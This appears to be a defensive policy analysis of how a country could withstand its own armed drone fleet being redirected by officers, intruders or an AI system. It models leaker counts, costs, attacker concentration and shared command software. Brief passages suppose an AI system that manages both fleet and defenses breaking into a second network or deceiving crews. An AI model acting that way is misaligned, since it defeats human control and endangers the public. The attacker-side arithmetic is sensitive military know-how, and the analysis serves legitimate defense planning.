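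The reusable bombers each fly twice in the first hour and use up all the charged batteries. After that, the chargers limit them to 250 flights an hour, so the remaining 2,000 bombs last eight hours. Cutting the depot's power might not help, since charging 250 batteries an hour takes only about 38 kilowatts, which a truck-mounted generator can supply. The attackers would also need soldiers or machines to change the batteries and load the bombs.

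The last row is closest to what Ukraine has endured. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025, according to Just Security, or almost 150 a day. Destroying factories doesn't quickly stop such a campaign if the attacker has a large stock. American forces said they had struck every Iranian factory that made Shaheds, yet six weeks into the war Iran could still carry out 60 to 90 drone attacks a day, according to the Mitchell Institute. People can sit in a basement for nine hours but not for two months, so against a rationed attack they would have to keep working between alarms, and repair crews would have to restore power and water repeatedly.

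The Mitchell Institute argues that defenders must attack storage areas, launch sites and operators as well as shoot at drones in flight. Ukraine did this when it struck 46 Russian drone operators' positions in one operation. Loyal soldiers facing a redirected fleet could drive straight to a depot. If they took the depot in the example two hours after the first launch, the reusable bombers would have flown 1,250 attacks instead of 3,000. The one-way drones would all have left before the soldiers arrived.

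## Adding up the layers against a small, regional and national attack

Jammers, interceptors and nets each stop some drones. To judge a country's defenses, we need to know how many drones get past all of them together. The estimates in this section assume that loyal people control every defense, recognize the attack and fire in time, so the defenses would probably do worse against a fleet that had really been redirected.

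### The Budget Office's model base

The Congressional Budget Office's model base, 5 miles on a side, could hold the important areas of more than 90 percent of American installations. Its $74 million defense consists of 4 radars, 4 interceptor systems, 12 fixed jammers, 16 handheld jammers with a range of about 550 yards, and a command-and-control network. Support costs another $5 million a year. The equipment lasts four or five years, partly because drones change quickly. If the Pentagon replaced everything once, defending 100 bases would cost about $20 billion over ten years.

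That total leaves out the crews, because the office expects the military to use soldiers it already has. If the Army added a company of 66 to each base, it would pay another $6.6 million per base each year. Split into three shifts, the company would have 22 people on duty at a time. The handheld jammers need 16 people and the interceptors need the eight pilots assumed earlier, so each shift would be two people short even before anyone was assigned to watch the radars.

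The office doesn't say how large an attack would overwhelm this defense. It assumes ideal conditions for each system. It also doesn't give the number of interceptors in a launcher or the share of drones each weapon stops, so we have to assume those numbers to estimate how many drones would get through.

### Counting the drones that get through

A simple formula gives the number of drones that get past one layer of defense:

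*leakers = A − k × min(A, C)*

Here *A* is the number of drones that reach the layer, *C* is the most it can engage during the attack, and *k* is the share of engaged drones it stops. The drones that get past one layer become *A* for the next. If 100 drones reach a layer that can engage 60 and stops a quarter of those, it stops 15 and 85 get past.

The next table lists the assumptions for the model base when the drones arrive evenly over an hour.

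| Layer | Most drones it can engage (assumed) | Share of those it stops (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | 60, from four launchers with 15 each | 25%, or one kill for every four flights, as in Ukraine |
| Fixed jammers | every drone that comes within range | 50%, because half the drones need a radio link and lose it in time |
| Handheld jammers | 720, from four soldiers close enough to help, at 20 seconds per drone | 20%, because the drones that are easiest to jam have already gone |

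In the three cases, 500 drones attack one site, 10,000 attack 50 sites and 100,000 attack 1,000 sites. The results assume that every site has the full $74 million defense and that the attacker divides the drones evenly.

| | Small | Regional | National |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones arriving at each site | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Stopped by interceptors | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Stopped by fixed jammers | 243 | 93 | 43 |
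| Stopped by handheld jammers | 48 | 18 | 8 |
| Leakers at each site | 194 | 74 | 34 |
| Leakers at all sites | 194 | 3,700 | 34,000 |
| Cost of equipping the sites | $74 million | $3.7 billion | $74 billion |

Between a third and two-fifths of the drones get through in each case. The national case looks best for any one site only because the state has spent $74 billion, more than it would cost to equip every military installation in the country. If it had equipped only 100 of the 1,000 sites, about 93,000 of the 100,000 drones would get through.

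The cheapest equipment stops most of the drones. The 12 fixed jammers cost about $13 million per base, and the 16 handheld ones cost $1.2 million, the bottom of the price range in Defense Daily's *CBO Says Upfront Costs To Protect Military Installations From Drones*. Together they would let 200 of the 500 drones through in the small case. The radars, interceptors and network cost about $60 million more and would stop only six more drones. A launcher with 15 interceptors is far too small for an attack by 500 drones. These layers still have value because radar gives the earliest warning and interceptors work when jamming doesn't.

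Passive protection reduces the harm further. Under the earlier assumptions, a leaker hurts three people on average if everyone is exposed, and 0.57 if 90 percent are under cover. The 500 drones in the small case would then hurt 1,500 people with no defenses, about 580 with the active defenses, and about 110 if 90 percent of people also took cover.

### The two assumptions that matter most

Some of these assumptions hardly affect the results. Doubling the number of handheld jammers would change nothing, because the soldiers can already engage every drone that reaches them. The results depend much more on how many drones need a radio link and how many the interceptors destroy.

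The table shows the total number of leakers when both of these change. The better-stocked site has 400 interceptors that hit 75 percent of the time, which is optimistic.

| Interceptors at each site | Drones that jamming can stop | Small | Regional | National |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, hitting 25% | half | 194 | 3,700 | 34,000 |
| 60, hitting 25% | none | 485 | 9,250 | 85,000 |
| 400, hitting 75% | half | 80 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
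| 400, hitting 75% | none | 200 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

If the drones fly without a radio link, the standard base stops only 15 of 500. In a large redirection, the drones are more likely to fly without a link than with one, since pilotless drones are the easiest to redirect.

More interceptors would help a great deal, and they are cheap compared with the rest of the base. Unmanned Aerial's *The Economics of Shooting Down a Drone With Another Drone* reports that the U.S. Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors during the war with Iran, at about $15,000 each. At that price, the 340 extra interceptors would cost $5.1 million, or 7 percent of the price of the base. Guiding them is harder than buying them. If each flight takes four minutes, a site that launches 400 in an hour will have about 27 in the air at once, which would require either 27 pilots or software that nobody has shown working at that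 scale.

The table allows only one shot at each drone. If the crews had time for a second shot at every survivor, the regional total with no jamming would fall from 2,500 to about 625. They often wouldn't have time if the drones took off nearby.

Timing also matters if the jammers work on one drone at a time. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the fixed systems can either fill a whole band with noise, as the first table assumes, or attack a single drone's channel. In the second mode, a system has to stay on one drone until that drone is disabled, and can't engage drones on other frequencies in the meantime. Suppose this takes 30 seconds and all 500 drones arrive within four minutes. The 12 systems could then engage at most 96 drones, the eight interceptor pilots would have time for one flight each, and about 440 drones would get through.

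### What an attacker gains by concentrating

Dividing the drones evenly in these cases favors the defender, because the attacker can choose the targets on the day of the attack, years after the state has to decide where to put its radars and launchers.

If the United States equipped all 824 installations with 60 interceptors each, it would own 49,440, nearly five for every drone in the regional case. But if the attacker sent all 10,000 drones to five bases, only the 300 interceptors at those bases could be used, because the rest would be too far away to help. About 850 drones would get through at each base, compared with 74 if the attacker divided the fleet among 50 sites. The Army has bought 13,000 Merops interceptors, enough for about 16 per installation.

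The attacker could also avoid the defended bases and strike power stations, ministries or towns, which the Budget Office's plan does not cover. If any of these targets would serve the attacker's purpose, defending some of them mainly changes which ones the attacker hits.

Range limits this advantage for small drones, which can mass only against sites near their depots, though long-range drones can gather from several states. Concentration also brings diminishing returns, because the 500th drone to hit a ministry does much less damage than the first.

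Both limits are reasons to defend fewer sites more heavily, starting with essential ones that have large drone depots nearby. A government could also keep some of its defenses mobile and position them at random. Mutzari and colleagues study this as a game in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker then picks the best response. The plan can be a set of probabilities instead of fixed positions. For example, ten mobile units placed at random among 100 sites would give each site a 10 percent chance of protection, and the attacker couldn't simply plan around them.

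In tests on maps of 80 cities, their method of placing defending drones did better than simpler rules based on earlier work. But in their model, the attacker can't see the defending drones until the two sides meet. A real attacker with surveillance drones overhead may be able to see them sooner and send the attack elsewhere.

### Why the usual cost comparison changes

Military writers often judge counter-drone defenses by comparing the price of an attacking drone with that of stopping it. If an enemy can keep sending cheap drones that the defender shoots down with expensive missiles, the defender will run out of missiles or money first. British Army Major Paul Gromley, quoted in Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems*, sees the use of cheap Shaheds as "a deliberate attempt to exhaust our exquisite capabilities." Interceptors that cost far less than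 a Shahed can make the attack more expensive than the defense.

Comparing the price of a drone with the price of the interceptor that destroys it assumes that each side pays for its own weapons. When a state's own fleet is redirected against it, the state has paid for both. Shooting down a $50,000 drone with a $15,000 interceptor would cost an enemy that had bought the drone $50,000, but here it costs the attacker nothing, and the state loses both weapons. The interception is still worthwhile if it saves lives or a power station, but the favorable price ratio is no longer a reason for it.

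The attacker's budget also stops being a limit. Someone who has seized the drones can use them on any target, including a $10,000 truck that an enemy may hesitate to attack with a $50,000 drone it had to pay for. But an attacker who doesn't control the factories can't replace the drones, so a defender who survives the first day has permanently reduced the threat, which is rarely true in a war against another country.

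When a government decides whether to buy a drone, it should also count the cost of defending against that drone. At $15,000 per interceptor and one kill for every four flights, destroying one drone costs $60,000. The original Drone Dominance plan was to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion. Buying enough interceptors to destroy all of them would cost about $20 billion at that rate, or about $7 billion if three in four interceptors hit.

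No government would buy that many interceptors, and it doesn't need to. Unlike a country facing an enemy, it decides how many drones the attacker can have. It could limit the number of armed drones within reach of its capital, based on how many the capital's defenses can stop. Storing warheads in a different town from the drones costs little compared with $60,000 per drone. Separating them would slow the response to a real enemy, which is a serious drawback at a border base but a much smaller one at a depot outside the capital.

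### What simulations show

The worked tables treat each weapon as acting alone. Simulations can show what happens when many drones on both sides react to one another.

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates up to 100 armed drones attacking a valuable target, with up to 400 armed defenders taking off from the target to meet them. In one run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons and speed. The attackers spread out and flew around the defenders, forcing them to give chase, then destroyed every defender and the target.

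Clark and colleagues summarize thousands of runs with an "effective" number of attackers, which is roughly the number of defenders at which the attack begins to fail. Their results fit this formula:

*effective attackers ≈ 5 × N × e^(−1.8 × Rd/Ra) × (fa/fd)^0.6*

Here *N* is the actual number of attackers, *Rd* and *Ra* are the ranges of the defenders' and attackers' weapons, and *fd* and *fa* are their rates of fire. The formula works when the defenders' range is at least about 60 percent of the attackers'. To win, the defenders need about twice the effective number of attackers. That may be too few, since about a fifth of the attackers are still undestroyed at that ratio on the fitted curve.

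Their paper compares two kinds of defender against 50 attackers. The formula requires about 99 defenders if they fire twice as fast as the attackers but have two-thirds of the range, and about 83 if they match the attackers in both respects. In this example, range matters more than rate of fire.

If the defenders' range is too short, the effective number of attackers rises 10 to 100 times. Fifty drones then count as 500 to 5,000, and no realistic number of defenders is enough. Clark and colleagues think the minimum range needed depends on how far the attackers swerve to avoid the defenders. A short-range weapon rarely gets close enough to fire at a drone that keeps steering away from it.

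That finding is a reason not to rely on handheld jammers and shotguns, but the factor of 10 to 100 doesn't apply directly to a redirected fleet. Most one-way drones can't shoot back, so the defenders would suffer fewer losses. The drones would also eventually have to fly toward their targets, where defenders could have guns in place. The study simulated only one scenario, and Clark and colleagues did not check the simulation against real drones.

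In simulations, interception rates also depend heavily on sensors. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) simulates six defending drones against ten attackers. With perfect sensing, the defenders intercepted 99.9 percent of the attackers. When the sensors sometimes missed attackers or misjudged their positions, the rate fell to 85.6 percent. The assumptions behind both figures favor the defense. The defenders could fly 3.5 times as fast as the fastest attackers and had secure communications. Each could also make repeated interceptions, while many real interceptors destroy themselves.

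*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates something closer to an attack from inside the fence. Four weapons have to stop fifty drones that start so close to their targets that a straight flight takes roughly 4 to 16 seconds. When the weapons chose their targets by a fixed rule, the drones did 52 percent of the greatest possible damage. Software trained on millions of practice steps cut this to 41 percent, but four weapons were still too few. The simulated drones followed fixed paths, and drones that adapted to the defense would probably have done more damage.

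*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) compares three sets of defensive tactics in simulation against attackers that dodge. When each defender chased the nearest attacker, about 17 percent of the attackers reached the target in the median run and 80 percent did in the worst. With either of the two more careful sets of tactics, the median was zero and the worst run was 25 percent. A government facing a single attack has reason to care about the worst run as well as the median. But the simulation uses a highly simplified model of interception, and its results would mean little for very fast drones.

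### What live tests show

The best live result comes from a June 2026 exercise in South Korea, in which eight Vulcan cannons fired at 50 low-flying drones from about a kilometer away (Mahmud 2026, *South Korea tests live-fire defenses against drone swarm*). The cannons destroyed 44, and a portable laser and five shotguns then destroyed the other six.

In terms of the leaker formula, the first layer engaged all 50 drones and stopped 88 percent of them, and the second stopped the rest. That is far better than the rates assumed for the model base, which has no guns, and it suggests that old antiaircraft guns could help defend a military site. If each gun destroyed 5.5 drones, as in the exercise, it would take about 91 guns to stop 500 drones arriving together.

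The exercise was easier than a real attack because the crews were expecting the drones and had their weapons ready. They also fired a dense barrage at a training range, where nobody lived underneath. Over a government district, rounds falling from such a barrage might do as much harm as some of the drones.

Other exercises have also been small compared with the cases here. Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026) reports that units in Project Flytrap, a multinational exercise in Lithuania with nearly 1,000 people, sometimes massed "tens of drones at a time." Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress the same month that there were "not good solutions" anywhere in the world for swarms attacking an Apache helicopter. An officer quoted in Ruitenberg's *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (2026) said drone technology was "a couple of steps ahead" of the means of stopping it.

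No public test has shown a defense stopping hundreds of drones at once, so the evidence for the small attack is extrapolated from about 50 drones to 500. The evidence for the regional and national attacks is weaker still, because nobody has tested a defense of many sites attacked at the same time.

### How large an attack the defenses could stop

Whether a defense holds depends on how many leakers the target can survive. A single drone can do great harm, as the strike at Port Shuaiba showed, and Iranian drones have left many American troops with traumatic brain injuries (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Ten leakers is a reasonable illustrative limit for a large base whose people are mostly under cover, but too many for a parliament in session.

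Working backward from ten leakers gives the largest attack that one site could stop.

| Defense at the site | Half the drones need a radio link | No drone needs a radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Model base: 60 interceptors, hitting 25% | 33 drones | 13 drones |
| Better-stocked base: 400 interceptors, hitting 75%, one shot per drone | 100 drones | 40 drones |
| Same, with a second shot at survivors | about 320 drones | 160 drones |

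The standard defense would hold against a few dozen drones at most, roughly the number used in the live tests. A well-stocked site might hold against 100 to 300, but only with guidance software that works far better than anything shown in public. Guns or microwave weapons could raise these numbers, especially against unshielded drones that arrive close together.

None of these versions would stop the small attack of 500 drones, but they could limit the damage, because even the standard base keeps out more than half of the drones if jamming works. In the regional attack, a government that had prepared its most important sites could probably keep some of them working, unless the attacker concentrated its drones on those sites. In the national attack, the defenses could protect at most a few heavily defended places, and most of the country would have no protection except roofs and basements.

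## Checking who controls the defenses, and whether they could be held separately

The estimates so far of how many drones would get through assume that loyal people control the radars, jammers and interceptors. But whoever redirects the fleet may control those too, in which case the launchers won't fire, however many interceptors they hold. The risk depends on how closely a country has linked its attack drones to its defenses. In 2026 the United States has been linking them more closely.

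### How the United States joins its fleet to its defenses

A Department of War memo of June 29, 2026, signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth, created a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, who directs the programs for drones in Groups 1 to 3, swarming software and counter-drone systems. The director of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, now works under the portfolio manager. So does the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which handles larger one-way attack drones. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), which reposts a Pentagon release, credits this one office with both the attack drones and the counter-drone systems that reached the Middle East this year.

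The portfolio manager sets technical standards for both kinds of equipment, decides when a system is ready for mass production, and can halt its delivery to units. But this authority "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces", so the manager can't order an interceptor crew to stand down.

The danger is instead that the office could approve the same flawed or secretly disloyal software for both attack drones and interceptors. The memo assigns other officials to protect the supply chain against infiltration. That is a useful check, but they answer to the same secretary.

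The fleet and the defenses against it may later come under shared command. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with a target date of October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Owen West, who runs the portfolio office, also leads Project Agincourt, the team preparing for the command. The command is separate from a regional unit with almost the same name, described in *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (JBSA News, 2026).

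The new command does not exist yet. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the President can create it without new legislation but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm its commander. The budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need a new law. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with weaker purchasing powers in the 2027 defense policy bill, which congressional leaders were still negotiating in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

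It is also unclear whether the command would take charge of counter-drone crews as well as attack drones. If it did, one headquarters could launch the fleet and tell the defenders to hold their fire. Congress could prevent this by leaving the crews under their existing commanders.

### Which software they share

The clearest link is Lattice, a command-and-control program made by the American company Anduril. Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*, describes an agreement to make it the common counter-drone system for the military and partner agencies. The task force wants them all to see the same air picture and coordinate their responses.

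The task force is also setting common standards, according to Air University, and the military has begun testing companies against them. In September 2026, at least 20 vendors took part in Falcon Peak, a counter-drone exercise in Arizona. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the vendors had to feed their sensor and targeting data into the testers' copy of Lattice. An official at the test site said the aim was to standardize how equipment connects.

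Lattice also connects the counter-drone defenses to the rest of the Army. The Army is using it to build its next battlefield command system (Defense One, 2026). On September 30 the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to bring that system into service, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The system is meant to put weapons, sensors and applications from across the force on one network.

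The evidence that attack drones will use the same software is weaker. The Pentagon is holding a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which would let one person direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026)). The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

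| Software | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | connects counter-drone sensors and weapons | the task force's common system |
| Next Generation Command and Control | connects Army weapons and sensors generally | Lattice-based prototype done; moving into service |
| Hivemind, from Shield AI | flies groups of LUCAS drones | selected by the Pentagon |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | lets one operator direct mixed drones | results not yet published |

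For now, the best-known swarm software for American attack drones comes from a different company than the command software for the defenses. That separation could disappear if the Pentagon connected both to the Army's new network, or if Anduril, which also makes attack drones, won the job of directing the fleet.

Two units can run the same program without sharing a network. If an air base and a drone depot each have their own copy of Lattice, on separate servers with separate passwords, an intruder who steals the depot's passwords can't use them at the base. But an intruder who finds a flaw in Lattice itself may be able to attack both. To judge the risk, an inspector would need to know which servers, accounts and update channels the sites share, and the Pentagon doesn't publish that.

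### How shared control changes the odds

A common-cause failure that took the defenses along with the fleet would make them useless, however strong they looked on paper. For one site, the chance of holding out is:

*P(hold) = P(available | redirection) × P(hold | available)*

The first factor is the chance that the defenses still work for loyal people if someone has redirected the fleet. The second is the chance that working defenses limit the damage to what the site can survive.

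Suppose a well-stocked base faces 100 drones, and its defenses have a 60 percent chance of holding if they are available. But the officers who redirected the drones also command the base's air defenses. There is perhaps a 20 percent chance that the crews recognize their orders as deceptive and fight the drones anyway, so the base's chance of holding is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent.

If a separate organization ran the same equipment with its own commander and software, and its defenses had a 90 percent chance of staying available, the chance of holding would rise to 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent. Buying better weapons without separating control would help much less. If improved interceptors raised the second factor from 60 to 90 percent, the jointly controlled base would still have only an 18 percent chance of holding.

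These percentages are illustrative, and the first factor depends heavily on who or what redirected the fleet. Against an intruder who has broken into only one model of attack drone, the defenses might have an 80 percent chance of being available under joint control and a 95 percent chance under separate control. Separation would then raise the chance of holding from 48 percent to only 57 percent. The case of an AI system that manages both networks is closer to the example of the officers, and separate control then helps only if the AI system can't break into the second organization or deceive its crews.

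Separate control weakens the defenses against an outside attacker, because they work better when they share radar and coordinate their fire. Suppose jointly controlled defenses have a 60 percent chance of holding when available, and separately controlled ones only 45 percent. If either kind has a 95 percent chance of being available against an outside attacker, joint defenses would hold 57 percent of the time and separate ones about 43 percent. If senior officers redirected the fleet, joint defenses would hold 12 percent of the time and separate ones about 41 percent.

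With these numbers, separation lowers protection against outsiders by about 14 percentage points and raises protection against the officers by about 29. If both kinds of attack did equal harm, separation would be worthwhile only if redirections made up more than a third of all attacks, which seems very unlikely. If a successful redirection did ten times as much harm, the threshold would fall to about 5 percent.

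A government can keep its main defenses connected and give a smaller, separate set to another organization at a few essential sites. This wouldn't weaken protection against outside attackers as long as the two sets didn't interfere with each other, so the main drawback would be the expense.

### Who else could lawfully stop a drone

The law affects who trains and buys equipment before an attack, and crews who fear prosecution will hesitate during one. In the United States, several groups besides the air-defense command have some authority to act.

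Section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense authorize military personnel to jam, seize or destroy drones that threaten certain facilities. It isn't limited to foreign or civilian drones, so it appears to cover the military's own. A base commander can act under this authority, but the secretary, who might be one of the plotters, grants it and could withdraw it.

American commanders also have a standing right and duty to defend their own units. That would let a crew fire at a drone diving on its base even after an order to stand down. It is less clear whether the crew could fire at a drone passing overhead on its way to the Capitol.

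A 2018 law gives the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice similar powers to protect certain people, buildings and events. The Secret Service and the FBI therefore have counter-drone authority that doesn't depend on the Pentagon, and the Department of Energy can protect nuclear sites. These agencies could act against an intruder or a group of generals. They offer much less protection against a President who has turned the fleet on the legislature, because he appoints and can dismiss their leaders.

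State and local police answer to governors, mayors or sheriffs, not the President, which makes them the most independent custodians in the United States. They had almost no authority to bring down drones until December 2025, when Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defense policy law. The act lets trained officers use approved equipment against drones that pose a credible threat to places such as stadiums, prisons and critical infrastructure. Congress wrote it with criminals and careless hobbyists in mind, and no court has decided whether it would protect an officer who shot down a military drone.

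Police still depend on the federal government, which trains officers and decides which equipment they may use. According to Air University, the task force's counter-drone marketplace also gives police access to Pentagon test data and approved products. The June 2026 memo put this marketplace under the portfolio manager, so the official responsible for much of the attack fleet also oversees a catalog police may choose their defenses from. Participants at a task force symposium also called for one air picture shared across jurisdictions. If that picture marked a redirected drone as friendly, police would see the same false label as the soldiers.

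Their equipment is also limited. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has a $500 million grant program for state and local counter-drone work. That would buy six of the Congressional Budget Office's base defenses, at $74 million each.

A governor commands the state's National Guard, but the President can call the Guard into federal service and take command of it. The Guard in Washington, D.C., reports to the President at all times.

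Private owners can do very little against a drone in flight. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and a person who deliberately destroys one can face up to 20 years in prison. Jammers are illegal for private use, and even using a receiver to decode a drone's signals may break wiretapping law. But owners can install cameras and most kinds of radar, put nets over their generators and build shelters. A hospital or power company could therefore pay for its own passive protection without asking the Pentagon.

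### What rival armed forces have done in coups

Governments have long tried to protect themselves against their own armies by keeping a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or militarized police, outside the army's chain of command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin studied it in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years.

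She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed in countries with such forces. A separate force is more likely to resist because it has its own commanders and stands to lose power or money if the army takes over. Plotters also have to win over or defeat more people. In Kenya in 1982, for example, part of the air force tried to seize power, but loyal army units and a paramilitary police force stopped it.

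But a new rival force can also provoke the coup it is supposed to prevent. De Bruin found that coup attempts became more likely after rulers created such a force, because regular officers resented losing money and status. Officers who overthrew Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 complained that his guard regiment was better equipped than the army. The guard fought for Nkrumah during the coup but was defeated.

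De Bruin also warns that rival forces can turn a coup attempt into a civil war. Sudan's Omar al-Bashir built up a militia called the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his own army. In 2019 its commander helped remove him, and in April 2023 the militia went to war with the army.

Rival forces may not cause all these effects. Rulers often create such forces because they already expect a coup, which could explain part of the rise in attempts. Most of the forces in the data also had rifles and armored vehicles that could take a palace or hold a city. A police unit with jammers and short-range interceptors can't do either, so regular officers should have less reason to fear it. Some danger remains because its weapons could still ground the army's surveillance drones or threaten helicopters.

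Another problem in applying this research to a redirected fleet is that presidential guards protect the ruler, and De Bruin measures success by whether the ruler survives. If the ruler sends the drones against the legislature, a force loyal to him makes matters worse. A separate counter-drone force would need to be loyal to the constitution, and more than one institution would have to control its budget and appointments.

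### Independent suppliers

Buying the defenses and the attack drones from different companies is the easiest way to separate them, because it needs no new armed force. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in any one command program. The attacker then has a 30 percent chance of controlling both the fleet and the defenses if they share a program, but a 9 percent chance if they use two unrelated programs.

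Programs from different companies are usually related, though, because they often use the same operating systems, chips and open-source code. If a flaw in a shared component accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points, the chance of losing both programs is about 14 percent. An AI system that is very good at finding flaws would also raise the 30 percent figure. If it rose to 90 percent for each program, even two unrelated programs would both fail 81 percent of the time.

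Common standards don't necessarily make this worse. With a standard connection, a government can replace one company's radar or interceptor with another's, and could mix suppliers more cheaply than if every product needed its own adapter. The risk increases when the standard requires products to connect through one company's program. At Falcon Peak, 20 companies supplied the sensors and weapons, but one company's software received all their data.

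The Pentagon has reasonable grounds for wanting this arrangement. Scher writes that before the Lattice agreement, the government managed dozens of separate contracts, and the systems it bought worked poorly together. Keeping a second program in reserve at the most important sites would preserve most of the shared system's benefit, but crews would have to train on both.

### Local manual control

Different software is little help if a distant headquarters can still switch the weapons off. Guns and hand-launched interceptors can stay off the network, but a site's other weapons need a way to disconnect and keep working. Someone at the site should decide when to disconnect, because an attacker could block an order from outside.

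Militaries already design systems to work through lost connections, which is part of what holding the defenses separately would require. The Army expects its new network to cope with interrupted connections between units thousands of miles apart, and in one test it ran more than 160 computers in the field under simulated cyber and electronic attack. A system that keeps working when an enemy cuts its links should also work when its own crew disconnects it. The software may still block a weapon from firing if it can't check a code or reach a licensing server, so the military would have to test each weapon while it is disconnected.

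The power to disconnect also brings risks. A nervous or disloyal crew could cut itself off from lawful commanders, and nobody could then tell it that an approaching aircraft was a medical helicopter. Requiring two people from different units to agree to disconnect would reduce this risk without sending the decision back to headquarters. The site could also announce by radio that it had disconnected, so friendly aircraft would stay away.

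### A different agency

In the United States, the best candidates to hold counter-drone defenses separately are state police forces and, for protecting Congress, the Capitol Police, who answer to Congress and not to the President. Germany set up a counter-drone unit in its federal police in December 2025, under the interior ministry. The unit is separate from the armed forces but not from the cabinet, so it offers more protection against a mutiny by generals than against misuse by the chancellor.

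Equipment to defend 20 sites in this way would cost about $1.5 billion at the Budget Office's price. Support and a company of 66 people per site, at military pay, would add roughly $230 million a year. A large state could afford that, but the standard base can hold off only a few dozen drones, so most sites would need more interceptors than the price includes.

Giving the defenses to a separate agency also makes mistakes like the Fort Hancock shootdown more likely, especially if police, soldiers and federal agents all had weapons in one capital. The agencies would have to share flight plans every day, and an attacker could falsify them. A police force could limit the damage by using its weapons only inside a small closed zone around the building it protects.

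A second agency that is independent of the military on an organization chart may not stay independent in a crisis. If it gets its radar picture, replacement parts and software updates from the military, the military can disable it without giving it an order. An inspector could check for this by listing everything the agency needs to detect and stop one drone, then marking what the fleet's commanders could withhold. If any marked item has no substitute, the defenses are not held separately.

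### Exercises with friendly drones as the attackers

In counter-drone exercises, the targets normally represent enemy drones. At Falcon Peak, they represented drones flown by cartels and hobbyists. No public exercise appears to have tested whether crews would stop drones that their screens marked as friendly, but a military could run such a test with unarmed drones.

1. A small team launches unarmed drones from the depot where the unit normally keeps them. Safety officers know about the flight, but the crews do not.
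2. The drones carry valid identification and then turn toward a protected building.
3. In some runs, the team also cuts the site's network connection or sends a false order to hold fire.
4. The crews respond with simulated shots, while observers record when they recognize the attack and how many drones they would have stopped.

This would give a government measured estimates of both factors in the formula. If crews fought back in 12 of 20 surprise drills, the best estimate of availability would be 60 percent. With so few drills, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent, so the government would need to repeat the exercise many times or run it at many sites.

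Crews who have done such a drill may become too ready to distrust friendly aircraft. The military would need to mix in runs where a friendly drone strays for an innocent reason, and count how often crews "shoot" it. Commanders may also dislike teaching soldiers to question a cease-fire order. A way to verify the order, such as phoning a second officer outside the fleet's chain of command, would mean crews don't have to guess. Even good results would not show how crews behave in a real coup, when they may sympathize with one side or fear for their families.

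### Defending everywhere or limiting the fleet

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known general case for decentralized defense in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that societies should favor technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a powerful central authority. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped it stay free and decentralized. On this view, a country where many towns and institutions can stop a drone attack is safer than one that relies on a single command.

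Part of the argument fits a redirected fleet well. Anyone planning to seize a country with drones would have to defeat or deceive many independent defenders, without knowing in advance which would fight. That uncertainty might discourage the attempt even if most of the defenses were weak. Decentralized defense also doesn't require anyone to predict whether the attacker will be a general, an intruder or an AI system.

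A town on its own couldn't stop even the small attack of 500 drones. Thousands of jammer owners could also do a lot of harm in ordinary years, and the attack may never happen. Nets, shelters, basements and local sirens fit Buterin's argument much better than jammers and interceptors, because they are hard to use against anyone else.

Other proposals apply to the fleet itself. Davidson and colleagues, who warn that AI could be used to carry out a coup, recommend building military AI systems that refuse to help with one, checking them for secret loyalties and spreading control among several people. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would ban some of these systems altogether. A state could also keep fewer armed drones near its cities, or store the warheads elsewhere. An outside office could ground the fleet with a remote shutdown if the attacker hadn't disabled it, but the shutdown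 would also have to be protected from enemies who might trigger it.

Limits on the fleet are usually cheaper than interceptors, and a locked warhead store works even if nobody sees the attack coming. But limits work only while officials enforce them, and defenders who rely on nothing else are unprotected once the limits are removed. A government at war will want its drones armed and ready, and a usurper with enough time can order the warheads moved.

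The two approaches conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Buterin himself doesn't rely on defense alone. In 2025 he proposed, as a last resort against dangerous AI, that large computing centers need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running. For drones, a government could limit the fleet so that any attack would be small enough for separately controlled defenses to stop.

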